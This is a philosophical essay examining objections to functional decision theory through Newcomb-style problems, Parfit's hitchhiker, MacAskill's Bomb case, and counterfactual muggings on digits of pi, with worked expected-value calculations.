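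In the forum discussion *I want to review FDT are my criticisms legitimate*, one participant objects that FDT overlooks functions that are correlated but not equivalent. Another asks whether an agent could treat this as uncertainty about whether they are equivalent. With the payoffs of the earlier dilemma between twins, suppose she has credence 0.9 that her function and the other player's return the same thing, and keeps this credence fixed whatever she supposes about her own output. Her options are then worth:

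- cooperate: 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900,000
- defect: 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 1,001,000 = 101,000

So she cooperates. But whether the two functions agree is a mathematical fact that depends on what each returns. She could instead hold the other function's output fixed and let the agreement change, in which case defecting is worth 1,000 dollars more. The 0.9 comes from her uncertainty, but that uncertainty doesn't give her a reason to hold the agreement fixed.

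Bentham's Bulldog also sees a paradox in FDT's treatment of identical players. He imagines playing a Prisoner's Dilemma against someone who has been psychologically identical to him at every moment before the game, and who then defects. If he defects as well, they were running the same algorithm, so he should have cooperated. If he cooperates, they were running different algorithms, so he should have defected. This is less serious than the problem of near copies, because the paradox arises only if his choice can determine which function he was computing. If both players compute the same deterministic function from the same input, that is already true before either acts, and both will defect. A follower of FDT can say that they both chose badly, since both would have cooperated if their function had returned "cooperate".

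### Which inputs count as the same

A decision function gives an output for each decision problem. Schwarz asked whether an agent can suppose a different output for one problem while holding her outputs for the others fixed. Suppose she faces two Newcomb problems. Today's predictor looks only at her nationality, so taking both boxes gains her 1,000 dollars. Tomorrow's predictor has simulated her, so taking one box is worth 979,000 dollars more than taking both. If she can suppose a change in today's output alone, she takes both boxes today and one tomorrow. But if supposing "two boxes" today also means supposing "two boxes" tomorrow, she takes one box today and gives up 1,000 dollars, even though she makes tomorrow's choice separately.

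The FDT equation seems to avoid this, because tomorrow's problem has a different node. But read this strictly, the equation may also disconnect her from tomorrow's predictor. He simulated her last week, before she had this morning's memories, so his simulation started from slightly different beliefs and its output is also a different node. She needs a way to count last week's input as the same as tomorrow's without counting today's problem as the same as tomorrow's, and the equation doesn't provide one.

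*Contaminated Worlds Theory* similarly asks what would change if FDT recommended two-boxing. FDT might make an exception for this input, it might use a different procedure throughout, or the name "FDT" might refer to another theory. The same choice arises if 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Addition might make an exception for this pair of numbers, but then how we group the numbers in a sum would matter, as it did for multiplication\*. If we keep the usual rules instead, we can subtract the same number from both sides until we get that 0 is not 0. MacAskill doubts that such a world could contain anything of value, because the laws of nature rely on mathematics and there might be no atoms.

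The post tentatively suggests discarding every supposition that leads to a contradiction. This would leave only the output that the function actually returns. However, it does not help an agent compare her options, because that comparison was meant to determine the output.

Procreation, Schwarz's case of a man deciding whether to have children, also depends on which inputs count as the same, since the man's father may have followed FDT in the same situation. Suppose the man values a happy childless life at 100, a miserable life with children at 80 and never having existed at 0. If he thinks there is a 30% chance that he would never have existed had FDT recommended childlessness, he values that recommendation at 0.7 × 100 = 70, which is less than 80, so FDT tells him to have children.

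A commenter on Schwarz's post objects that the story leads to a regress. The father would have had children only because of what he believed about his own father, and so on back to a first ancestor who had no such reason and stayed childless. Schwarz replies that he never meant the connection to be certain, and that he sees no statistical sense in which followers of FDT do better here than followers of CDT. The regress can also stop if the father mistakenly believed that the grandfather followed FDT, when the grandfather had never heard of it. Yudkowsky and Soares could then exclude the case because they claim success for FDT only where the agent's beliefs are accurate, though the error would be the father's and not the son's.

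A better defence is that the father's input was different. He had a different wife and different memories, and lived in a different decade, so on the strict reading his choice was a separate node. But a predictor's simulation also starts from slightly different beliefs, and FDT requires the simulation's output to change with the agent's. Replying that the predictor was modelling the agent and the father was not would also rule out cooperation with the distant twin, who wasn't modelling anyone either.

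### Making the predictor cruder

FDT's advice in Newcomb's problem changes if the predictor is crude enough, like the one who relied on the agent's profession. Levinstein and Soares give a similar example, in which 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes and the predictor looks only at the agent's eye colour. They say that a blue-eyed follower of FDT takes both boxes. Yet when they discuss a Death who finds people by consulting an appointment book, they say that the entry does depend on the agent's decision function, as long as the book is reliable. In an earlier version of the paper, they held that good predictors use the same decision procedures as the people they predict, or similar ones.

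The eye-colour predictor is right about 99% of blue-eyed people, so reliability alone can't be what matters. The difference seems to be that this predictor is wrong about every blue-eyed person who takes one box, whereas a reliable book would be right about those people too. The distinction is sensible, but it relies on a judgment about what the book would have contained if the person had chosen differently, and FDT was meant to supply that judgment.

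MacAskill argues that there is no sharp line between a statistical regularity and a prediction. Suppose that a physical process both inclines people to take one box and causes money to appear in the opaque box. FDT recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose that a person sees from the process that the agent will take one box, and so puts the money in. MacAskill expects followers of FDT to switch to one-boxing because someone is now making a prediction, but he finds it arbitrary that a person's involvement should matter. If we made this person gradually less intelligent, until he no longer understood what he was doing, FDT's advice would at some point switch back to two-boxing. MacAskill also describes a series of cases without a person, in which the process itself gradually becomes more complicated and more like a predictor.

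A commenter who had edited Levinstein and Soares's paper replies that the process is still upstream of the agent's decision even when somebody looks at it, so the agent should keep taking both boxes. This answers the first step, but a brain scan also records something upstream of her decision. The series can start again from the gene, because between a predictor who reads one gene and a predictor who copies her whole brain, there could be others who know her temperament, her habits or half of her neural wiring.

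Both this commenter and Demski also deny that a sudden flip is a defect. Someone choosing between two hotels will switch abruptly if the price of one creeps up past the price of the other. But at that point the two hotels are equally good, so it hardly matters which one she picks. To see whether the predictors are similar, let *d* be the difference that the agent's output makes to the probability that the opaque box is full. Then:

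gain from taking one box instead of two = 1,000,000 × *d* − 1,000

For the predictor who is right 99% of the time, *d* = 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, and one-boxing gains 979,000 dollars. If *d* falls gradually to zero along the series, the gain shrinks smoothly and FDT's advice changes when *d* is 0.001, where the options are equally good. The commenters are right about this version. But if a system either computes her function or doesn't, *d* could drop from 0.98 to 0 in a single step. One-boxing would then go from gaining 979,000 dollars to losing 1,000, and MacAskill's objection would stand.

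Functional decision theorists therefore need dependence to come in degrees. Demski suggests how even a forecast based on nationality might depend slightly on the agent. If she is Scottish, and a tenth of Scots were influenced as she was by the same childhood fairy tale, perhaps they would also choose differently if she did. This would change the figures behind the forecast, though perhaps not by enough to change the forecast. An agent could also let *d* reflect her credence that the predictor computes her function. But this requires a fact about whether the predictor computes her function, and the example of the foreign calculator was meant to show that there is none.

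### Pragmatic FDT

Two proposals from 2026 try to define FDT without a theory of impossible suppositions. *Understanding Functional Decision Theory as Program Search* starts from a computable representation of the agent's environment and defines FDT as a search over programs. That representation would already have to specify which parts of the environment change when the agent's program changes, so the proposal seems to assume what MacAskill disputes.

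The other proposal, called pragmatic FDT, addresses him directly. It leaves aside the question of whether two algorithms are really the same, and the agent acts only on equivalences that she can construct, test and exploit. She decides in four steps:

1. She works out which act CDT recommends and how much she expects to gain from it. This act is her default.
2. She looks for isomorphisms between her own decision process and other parts of the world.
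3. For each isomorphism, she finds the best mapping from inputs to outputs, on the assumption that choosing a mapping for herself also sets the corresponding process. She weights the result by the probability that the isomorphism is real. If it isn't, the world behaves as CDT expects.
4. If the best result beats her default, she adopts that mapping. Otherwise she takes the default.

If *f* is the mapping she chooses and φ is the relabelling, the other process computes:

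*g* = φ ∘ *f* ∘ φ⁻¹

*g* translates an input into her terms, applies *f* and translates the answer back. For the foreign calculator, φ leaves the sums alone and reverses the sign of the answers. If *f* takes 6288 + 1048 to 7336, *g* takes it to −7336, and this holds whatever the minus sign means. The relabelling also groups equivalent inputs together, and likewise outputs, so every way of typing 2 + 2 counts as one input. Similarly, an agent could count last week's beliefs and today's as the same input if the difference didn't affect her choice.

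An agent can test an isomorphism with ordinary methods. Two machines running the same code are an easy case. Two different sorting programs can also be equivalent, since they return the same lists. If she can't look inside a system, she can feed it varied inputs and look for outputs that differ from those of her own process. She can also run randomised trials on a predictor to learn whether it tracks people's decisions or only their genes.

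In Newcomb's problem, suppose she starts with credence 0.5 that the opaque box is full, and is 90% sure that the predictor has run a perfect simulation of her. Her default is to take both boxes, which she values at 501,000 dollars. Step 3 gives:

- one box: 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 500,000 = 950,000
- both boxes: 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 501,000 = 51,000

One-boxing beats the default, so she takes one box.

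Step 4 needs a repair, however. Suppose she knows that she follows pragmatic FDT, expects to take one box, and is therefore certain that the opaque box is full. Under CDT, taking both boxes is worth 1,001,000 dollars. Taking one is worth only 1,000,000 dollars, so it no longer beats the default and she takes both. She can avoid this by also using step 3's weights to evaluate the default act. Taking both boxes is then worth 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 1,001,000 = 101,000 dollars, so she takes one box.

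Pragmatic FDT accepts that its advice flips along a series of predictors, and even flips twice:

| Predictor | Connection to the agent's choice | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Goes by nationality | None that she can use | Both boxes |
| Perceptive person with a good instinct for people | Real but limited | Usually both boxes |
| Runs a simulation of her | Isomorphism | One box |
| Runs a simulation that she can recognise from inside | Isomorphism, but she can tell which case she is in | One box if simulated, both if real |

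The advice about the perceptive person conflicts with the theory's calculation. If her credence that the box is full is 0.5 and there is a 1% chance that his forecast follows her choice, one-boxing is worth 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 0.99 × 500,000 = 505,000 dollars, more than the default of 501,000. Applied consistently, the four steps recommend one-boxing against anyone who can predict her choice even slightly. The theory's advice therefore depends less on exactly what counts as a prediction, which helps the theory answer MacAskill's series.

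The reply to the economy example is that a person can ignore the possibility of an isomorphism between her brain and the economy, because nobody has found one she could exploit. This is reasonable advice for real decisions. But if she found such an isomorphism and could test it, she would have to take it into account, though MacAskill would still think it irrelevant to her choice.

Pragmatic FDT therefore handles the foreign calculator case but leaves the original question about dependence open. Testing can show that *g* matches what *f* actually returns on every input she tries, but not what *g* would return if *f* returned something different on those inputs. In the example of the two programs with thresholds of 50 and 55, a test restricted to scores above 55 would show that both programs cooperate, but not whether *g* would still cooperate if *f* defected at a score of 80. Step 3 assumes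 that *g* would not. A causal decision theorist could accept every test result and still reject that assumption.

It also changes the theory. For Yudkowsky and Soares, an agent's graph ought to represent subjunctive dependence. In pragmatic FDT, an equivalence matters only if the agent can find and use it, and two agents in the same situation may rightly choose differently because one is better at finding equivalences. An agent who has a distant twin but can't examine its program has no isomorphism to test, so she falls back on CDT and defects.

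## Parfit's hitchhiker and effects already seen

An agent who has already seen an effect of her choice may not know how to use her graph, even if she knows exactly which systems compute her function. In a problem that goes back to the philosopher Derek Parfit, she finds out what the predictor did before she chooses, rather than afterward as in the usual Newcomb's problem.

In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 there and give it to him. He can't enforce the deal, but he detects lies with 99% accuracy. Dying would cost her the equivalent of $1,000,000. She has now arrived in the city and has to decide whether to pay.

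A follower of CDT doesn't pay, because nothing she does now can affect the ride she has already had. A follower of EDT doesn't pay either. She already knows she is in the city, so paying would only be evidence that she was $1,000 poorer. Both could foresee this in the desert, so neither could honestly promise to pay, and the driver would very probably leave them there.

A follower of FDT asks which output her function should return when she finds herself in the city. Her expected losses in dollars are:

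- pay: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,990
- refuse: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

The 0.01 is the chance that the driver misjudges the hitchhiker. She pays, but to evaluate refusing, she has to imagine that she very probably died in the desert, even though she is standing in front of a cash machine.

### Two full boxes

The same structure appears in Newcomb's problem if both boxes are transparent. The predictor fills the large box if it predicts that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would leave the 1,000 dollars behind. The agent now sees two full boxes. Most people would take both, yet many of them would also pay the driver. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the framing misleads them, since death is vivid in one story and the extra money is vivid in the other. They also mention that cheating the driver means betraying someone who saved your life. That could be a good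 reason to treat the cases differently, because the dollar amounts don't include what an agent who cares about keeping promises gains by paying.

In the FDT graph for the transparent boxes, the agent's function has one node for its output when she sees a full box and another for its output when she sees an empty one. The forecast determines which of them controls her act. Let *q* be her credence that she would take both boxes if the large one were empty. Since she sees a full box, she intervenes on the node for that input:

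- one box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000*q* = 990,000 + 10*q*
- both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000*q* = 10,010 + 990*q*

She would take the 1,000 dollars if the large box were empty, so *q* is 1. One-boxing is then worth 990,010 dollars and two-boxing 11,000, so she leaves the 1,000 dollars behind.

The agent never conditions on seeing the full box, but she still uses the observation, because it determines which node she sets. MacAskill worries that an agent who relies on her original probabilities would also ignore ordinary evidence. In his example, someone expects to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, tastes both, and finds that she prefers hummus. Abram Demski replies that she is choosing what to do in response to liking hummus better. That choice only matters in cases where she does like it better, and hummus is the better choice in those cases even by her original probabilities.

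Yudkowsky and Soares support one-boxing with an argument about information. A follower of EDT who can see into the boxes takes both, so she expects only 11,000 dollars. If she wore a blindfold and the predictor took this into account, she would face the ordinary Newcomb's problem and expect 990,000 dollars. She would therefore pay up to 979,000 dollars to avoid seeing what the boxes contain, while a follower of FDT would gain nothing from a blindfold.

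They also repeat their argument that if an agent would gain by training herself to take one box, a good theory should have her take one box without the training. MacAskill prefers to judge dispositions and acts separately, each by its own consequences, and calls this view global CDT. On this view, it may be right to be the sort of person who pays drivers, since such people get rides, and still wrong to pay once in the city. The two verdicts are consistent because they are about different things, but the view gives someone in the city no reason to act on the disposition that saved her life.

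### Whether to forget

A follower of CDT never has to decide how to treat effects she has already seen, because the effects of an act lie in its future. *Operationalizing FDT* points out that this hides an ambiguity in the do-operator. After cutting the arrows into a node, an agent could either condition on its new value while keeping everything she knows, or first forget the values of all downstream nodes. The two procedures agree for an act in an ordinary causal graph, because she hasn't yet observed any downstream values to forget.

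They disagree in a logical graph because "I am in the city" is downstream of "my function returns 'pay'", and the hitchhiker already knows that she is in the city. The same question arises in a physical graph if she intervenes on her decision rule instead of her act, as in updateless CDT, because the rule had effects before she acted.

She also has to decide whether to cut the incoming arrows at all, which makes four versions of the operator:

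| | Keep downstream observations | Forget downstream observations |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the arrows into the output | Refuses to pay | Pays |
| Leave those arrows in place | Refuses to pay (this is EDT) | Pays |

If the hitchhiker remembers that she has already reached the city, refusing to pay leaves her alive with an extra 1,000 dollars. If she forgets this, she compares an expected loss of 10,990 dollars from paying with one of 990,000 dollars from refusing. Even when she remembers, she could still pay if she had committed herself beforehand.

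The two versions that pay act differently when something upstream of the agent's output also affects what she cares about. In the logical version of XOR Blackmail, for example, only the agent who leaves the incoming arrows in place burns the 10 dollars. Hebbar also expects this agent to be more willing to cooperate with distant strangers merely because their choices correlate with hers. He finds it unclear which version is better.

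Yudkowsky and Soares reach the same result in the hitchhiker's problem without requiring the agent to forget anything, since their agent never conditions on being in the city. Their method also applies more broadly, because the agent doesn't condition on any observation, even those unrelated to its output.

Forgetting is harder to define than the table suggests. Hebbar asks how an agent could forget the value of a logical fact without forgetting how that fact is related to others. A similar problem can arise with observations. Suppose the hitchhiker learned how well the driver detects lies only by talking to him on the way to the city. That conversation is downstream of her output, and if she forgets it, she also forgets how her output is connected to the rescue.

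Chris Leong (2019), in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, hopes that agents can forget some of what they know instead of supposing something impossible. With a perfect predictor and transparent boxes, an agent who sees the million must be someone who takes only that box, so only one choice is consistent with what she knows. Leong would erase what she knows about her own choice, and therefore also her knowledge that the box is full. Two consistent possibilities remain. She either sees a full box and takes only that one, or sees an empty box and takes both. The first is better, so she should take one box.

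Both stories are possible, which is an advantage over FDT. But as Leong acknowledges, the comparison now counts the payoff of whoever reaches the end of the problem, whatever she saw on the way, rather than only that of the agent who sees a million dollars. A causal decision theorist can agree about which story is better and still say that the agent in front of the full box should take both boxes.

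### A bomb in plain sight

MacAskill presses this point with a case he calls Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a live bomb, and she will burn slowly to death if she takes it. The right one is empty, but taking it costs 100 dollars. A predictor who died long ago simulated her and put a bomb in the left box if she took the right one in the simulation. Such predictions are wrong once in a trillion trillion (10²⁴) cases. The predictor left a note saying that the simulation had predicted she would take the right box, so the bomb is in the left one. She is the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict her choices again.

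FDT tells her to take the left box. If her function returned "left", the simulation would almost certainly have taken the left box too. There would then be no bomb, and she would save 100 dollars. If burning to death is as bad for her as losing *B* dollars, her expected losses are:

- left: *B* / 10²⁴
- right: about 100

So she takes the left box unless *B* is more than 10²⁶ dollars.

MacAskill thinks this violates one of the most basic constraints on a decision theory, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent who is certain of the state of the world and of each option's payoff should take the option with the highest payoff. He adds that a similar principle could cover agents who are only nearly certain.

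The bomb case is worse for FDT than Parfit's hitchhiker. Someone who pays drivers nearly always ends up alive in the city, so she has already benefited from her policy when she has to pay. Someone who takes the left box even when she sees a bomb in it will see one only if the predictor has made a mistake, and then she dies because of her policy. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that following FDT can mean doing badly in the world the agent actually observes.

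Demski defends FDT's advice in the comments on MacAskill's post. He thinks that anyone who states a decision problem should have in mind a definite way of putting agents into it, and that we should judge agents by how they do across all the possible outcomes. Out of 10²⁴ agents who would take the left box, about one burns to death and the others each save 100 dollars. He says that objecting to this policy because of the one who burns is like losing a bet at trillion-trillion-to-one odds and then calling the bet irrational. The defence doesn't need any impossible suppositions either. We can draw the problem as a tree of chances and choices, fix a strategy, and weight the outcome at the end of each branch by its probability. CDT also requires the strategy to be the best one from every point in the tree onwards.

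The comparison with the gambler leaves out that the agent can still take the right-hand box. A gambler who could withdraw her stake after seeing a losing roll would be foolish not to. Demski could answer that nobody offers good odds to gamblers who withdraw. That is a good reason to commit before the dice fall, but it doesn't show that someone who made no binding commitment should burn to death. Expected values can't settle the question, because the two sides calculate them from different points in the decision tree.

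Wei Dai, whose updateless theory was a forerunner of FDT, notes that MacAskill doesn't specify what the simulation saw. If it saw an empty left box, the forecast didn't depend on what the agent does when she sees a bomb, so an updateless agent takes the right box like everyone else. If it saw a bomb, the agent can't tell whether she is the simulation. Someone who cares only about herself might reason that a simulation ends as soon as it chooses, so she loses nothing by assuming she is real and taking the right box. Updateless decision theory can't represent this kind of selfishness, because it assigns utilities to whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me". Wei Dai thinks people may well be selfish in this way, and that a decision theory for them should perhaps allow for it.

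### A mugging on a digit of pi

Demski's defence relies on there being some chance that things go differently, and in Bomb the predictor could have made a different forecast. Weighing all the branches is harder when one of them is mathematically impossible.

In a puzzle called counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for 100 dollars. If it lands heads, the predictor gives her 10,000 dollars, but only if she would have paid on tails. In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), Vladimir Nesov replaces the coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. The digit is 8, which is even, so the predictor asks for 100 dollars. It explains that she would have received 10,000 dollars if the digit had been odd, provided that she pays when it is even.

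Before she knows the digit, her credence that it is odd is 0.5, so a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950 dollars and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Once she knows that the digit is 8, paying costs her 100 dollars and gains her nothing "in the real mathematical universe", as *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* (2017) puts it. She can't say that the digit might have been odd in the way she could say that a coin might have landed heads.

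Making the agent forget what is downstream of her output doesn't help, because the digit of pi doesn't depend on her output. Hebbar's version of FDT therefore refuses to pay unless we add a separate rule that makes it updateless about mathematics. His agent ignores observations but learns from its own reasoning. This seems to imply that an agent should pay if she reads the digit off a calculator but refuse if she works it out in her head. Hebbar admits that the boundary between internal reasoning and using a calculator is "arbitrary and ugly".

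*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) gives an argument for paying in both cases. A program that can't compute the digit has to write a successor that can, and the successor will face the mugging. Any winnings or losses go to the original program. Choosing whether the successor should pay therefore amounts to accepting or refusing a bet that wins 10,000 dollars if the digit is odd and loses 100 if it is even. A program willing to bet on digits of pi will accept, so it writes a successor that pays even when the digit is as obvious to the successor as 2 + 2 = 4.

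If the original program would refuse to pay after computing the digit itself, it has a reason to rewrite itself before doing the computation. A theory that avoids this seems to need a fixed "logical prior", a set of credences about mathematics that the agent keeps using to judge her policies whatever she later proves. She would have to keep making sacrifices for the sake of worlds she knows are impossible.

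### How far back to go

A logical prior has to come from some state of ignorance, and her choice can depend on which. *Two Types of Updatelessness*, also by Demski, suggests a mugging that turns on whether a large number is prime, and asks how many tests for primality the agent may use before she settles on a policy. Suppose the number has about a hundred digits and is not prime. The predictor asks for 100 dollars and would have given her 10,000 if it had been prime. About one number in 230 of this size is prime. The value of a policy of paying then changes as she learns more:

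| What she knows about the number | Chance that it is prime | Value of paying, in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Only its size | 1 in 230 | −56 |
| It is odd | 1 in 115 | −12 |
| It is odd and not divisible by 3 | 1 in 77 | +32 |
| It is not prime | 0 | −100 |

Only an agent who reasons from the third row pays, and no row is obviously the right one. She should know enough to understand the problem, but not so much that the mugging is pointless. Demski sees no clear line between too little knowledge and too much.

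One commenter on Demski's post suggests that the agent should ask how the predictor chose the fact. If the predictor searches for complicated falsehoods and then offers rewards on the condition that they are true, the agent shouldn't pay, however unsure she once was about them. Demski at first defends using the agent's own prior, since an agent who chooses her policy that way has no reason to rewrite herself. He also points out that some muggings are bad deals. An agent shouldn't give up 10 dollars for the sake of a million in a world that seemed incredibly unlikely to her from the start, just because the predictor thought it likely.

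According to *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, some updateless decision theorists take the strongest view, that an agent should choose her commitments from a standpoint before she existed, in case others examined her code when deciding whether to create her. She would then know nothing about the universe except what she could work out by pure reason, and any fault in her prior would matter far more.

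A fixed prior can also lose an agent a lot of money. In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), Demski imagines a predictor who returns a week after a counterfactual mugging and asks for money again on the basis of the same coin toss. The agent's prior still gives heads and tails equal chances, so she pays again. At 100 dollars a week, she would lose 5,200 dollars in a year on a coin that she already knows landed tails. Under open-minded updatelessness, an agent may revise her prior when she becomes aware of new possibilities or reflects on how to set priors, but then she can't be sure that she will keep to the policy she chose.

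The mugging on pi also requires the predictor to evaluate a counterlogical. When the digit is odd, the predictor has to determine what the agent would do if the digit were even. Nesov suggests surgery on the agent's program, in which the predictor finds the part that computes whether the digit is odd, replaces its result with the wrong answer, and runs the rest. A commenter asks what would happen if the question were whether 1 is even. So much of a program depends on that fact that there seems to be no objective answer, only whatever the predictor's method produces. The predictor could instead simulate *telling* the agent that the digit is even, which is an ordinary input, but an agent who can compute the digit would notice the lie.

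*Doubts about Updatelessness* (2018) argues that this makes the mugging unfair. Suppose the digit is odd, so the predictor has 10,000 dollars to give away. Two agents both know the digit, and neither would pay if she believed it was even. One computes the digit in a straightforward way, so the surgery succeeds. The simulation of her believes that the digit is even and refuses to pay, so she gets nothing. The other computes it in a roundabout way that the surgery misses. The simulation of her still believes that the digit is odd, realises that its scenario is impossible, and pays because no real money is lost. She gets the 10,000 dollars. The agents differ only in how they do arithmetic, but Yudkowsky and Soares claim success for FDT only in problems where the outcome depends on what agents do.

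The post also proposes a way to decide how much to forget. Before choosing a policy, an agent should learn everything that the predictor's supposition leaves unchanged. Suppose a mugging pays 2 dollars if a hidden bit is 1, provided the agent would pay 1 dollar if it is 0. She can first look at a second bit, which matches the hidden one 75% of the time. If she doesn't look, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 dollars. If she looks and sees a 1, paying is worth 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 1 = 1.25 dollars. If she sees a 0, paying is worth 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.25 dollars, so she refuses. Looking first is therefore worth 0.5 × 1.25 = 0.625 dollars on average, more than not looking.

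This works only if the predictor keeps the second bit the same when imagining a different hidden bit. If the second bit changes too, she does better by choosing her policy without looking. The puzzle can specify which bits stay the same, but if it used a digit of pi instead, she would need to know which parts of arithmetic the predictor keeps the same when supposing that the digit is different.
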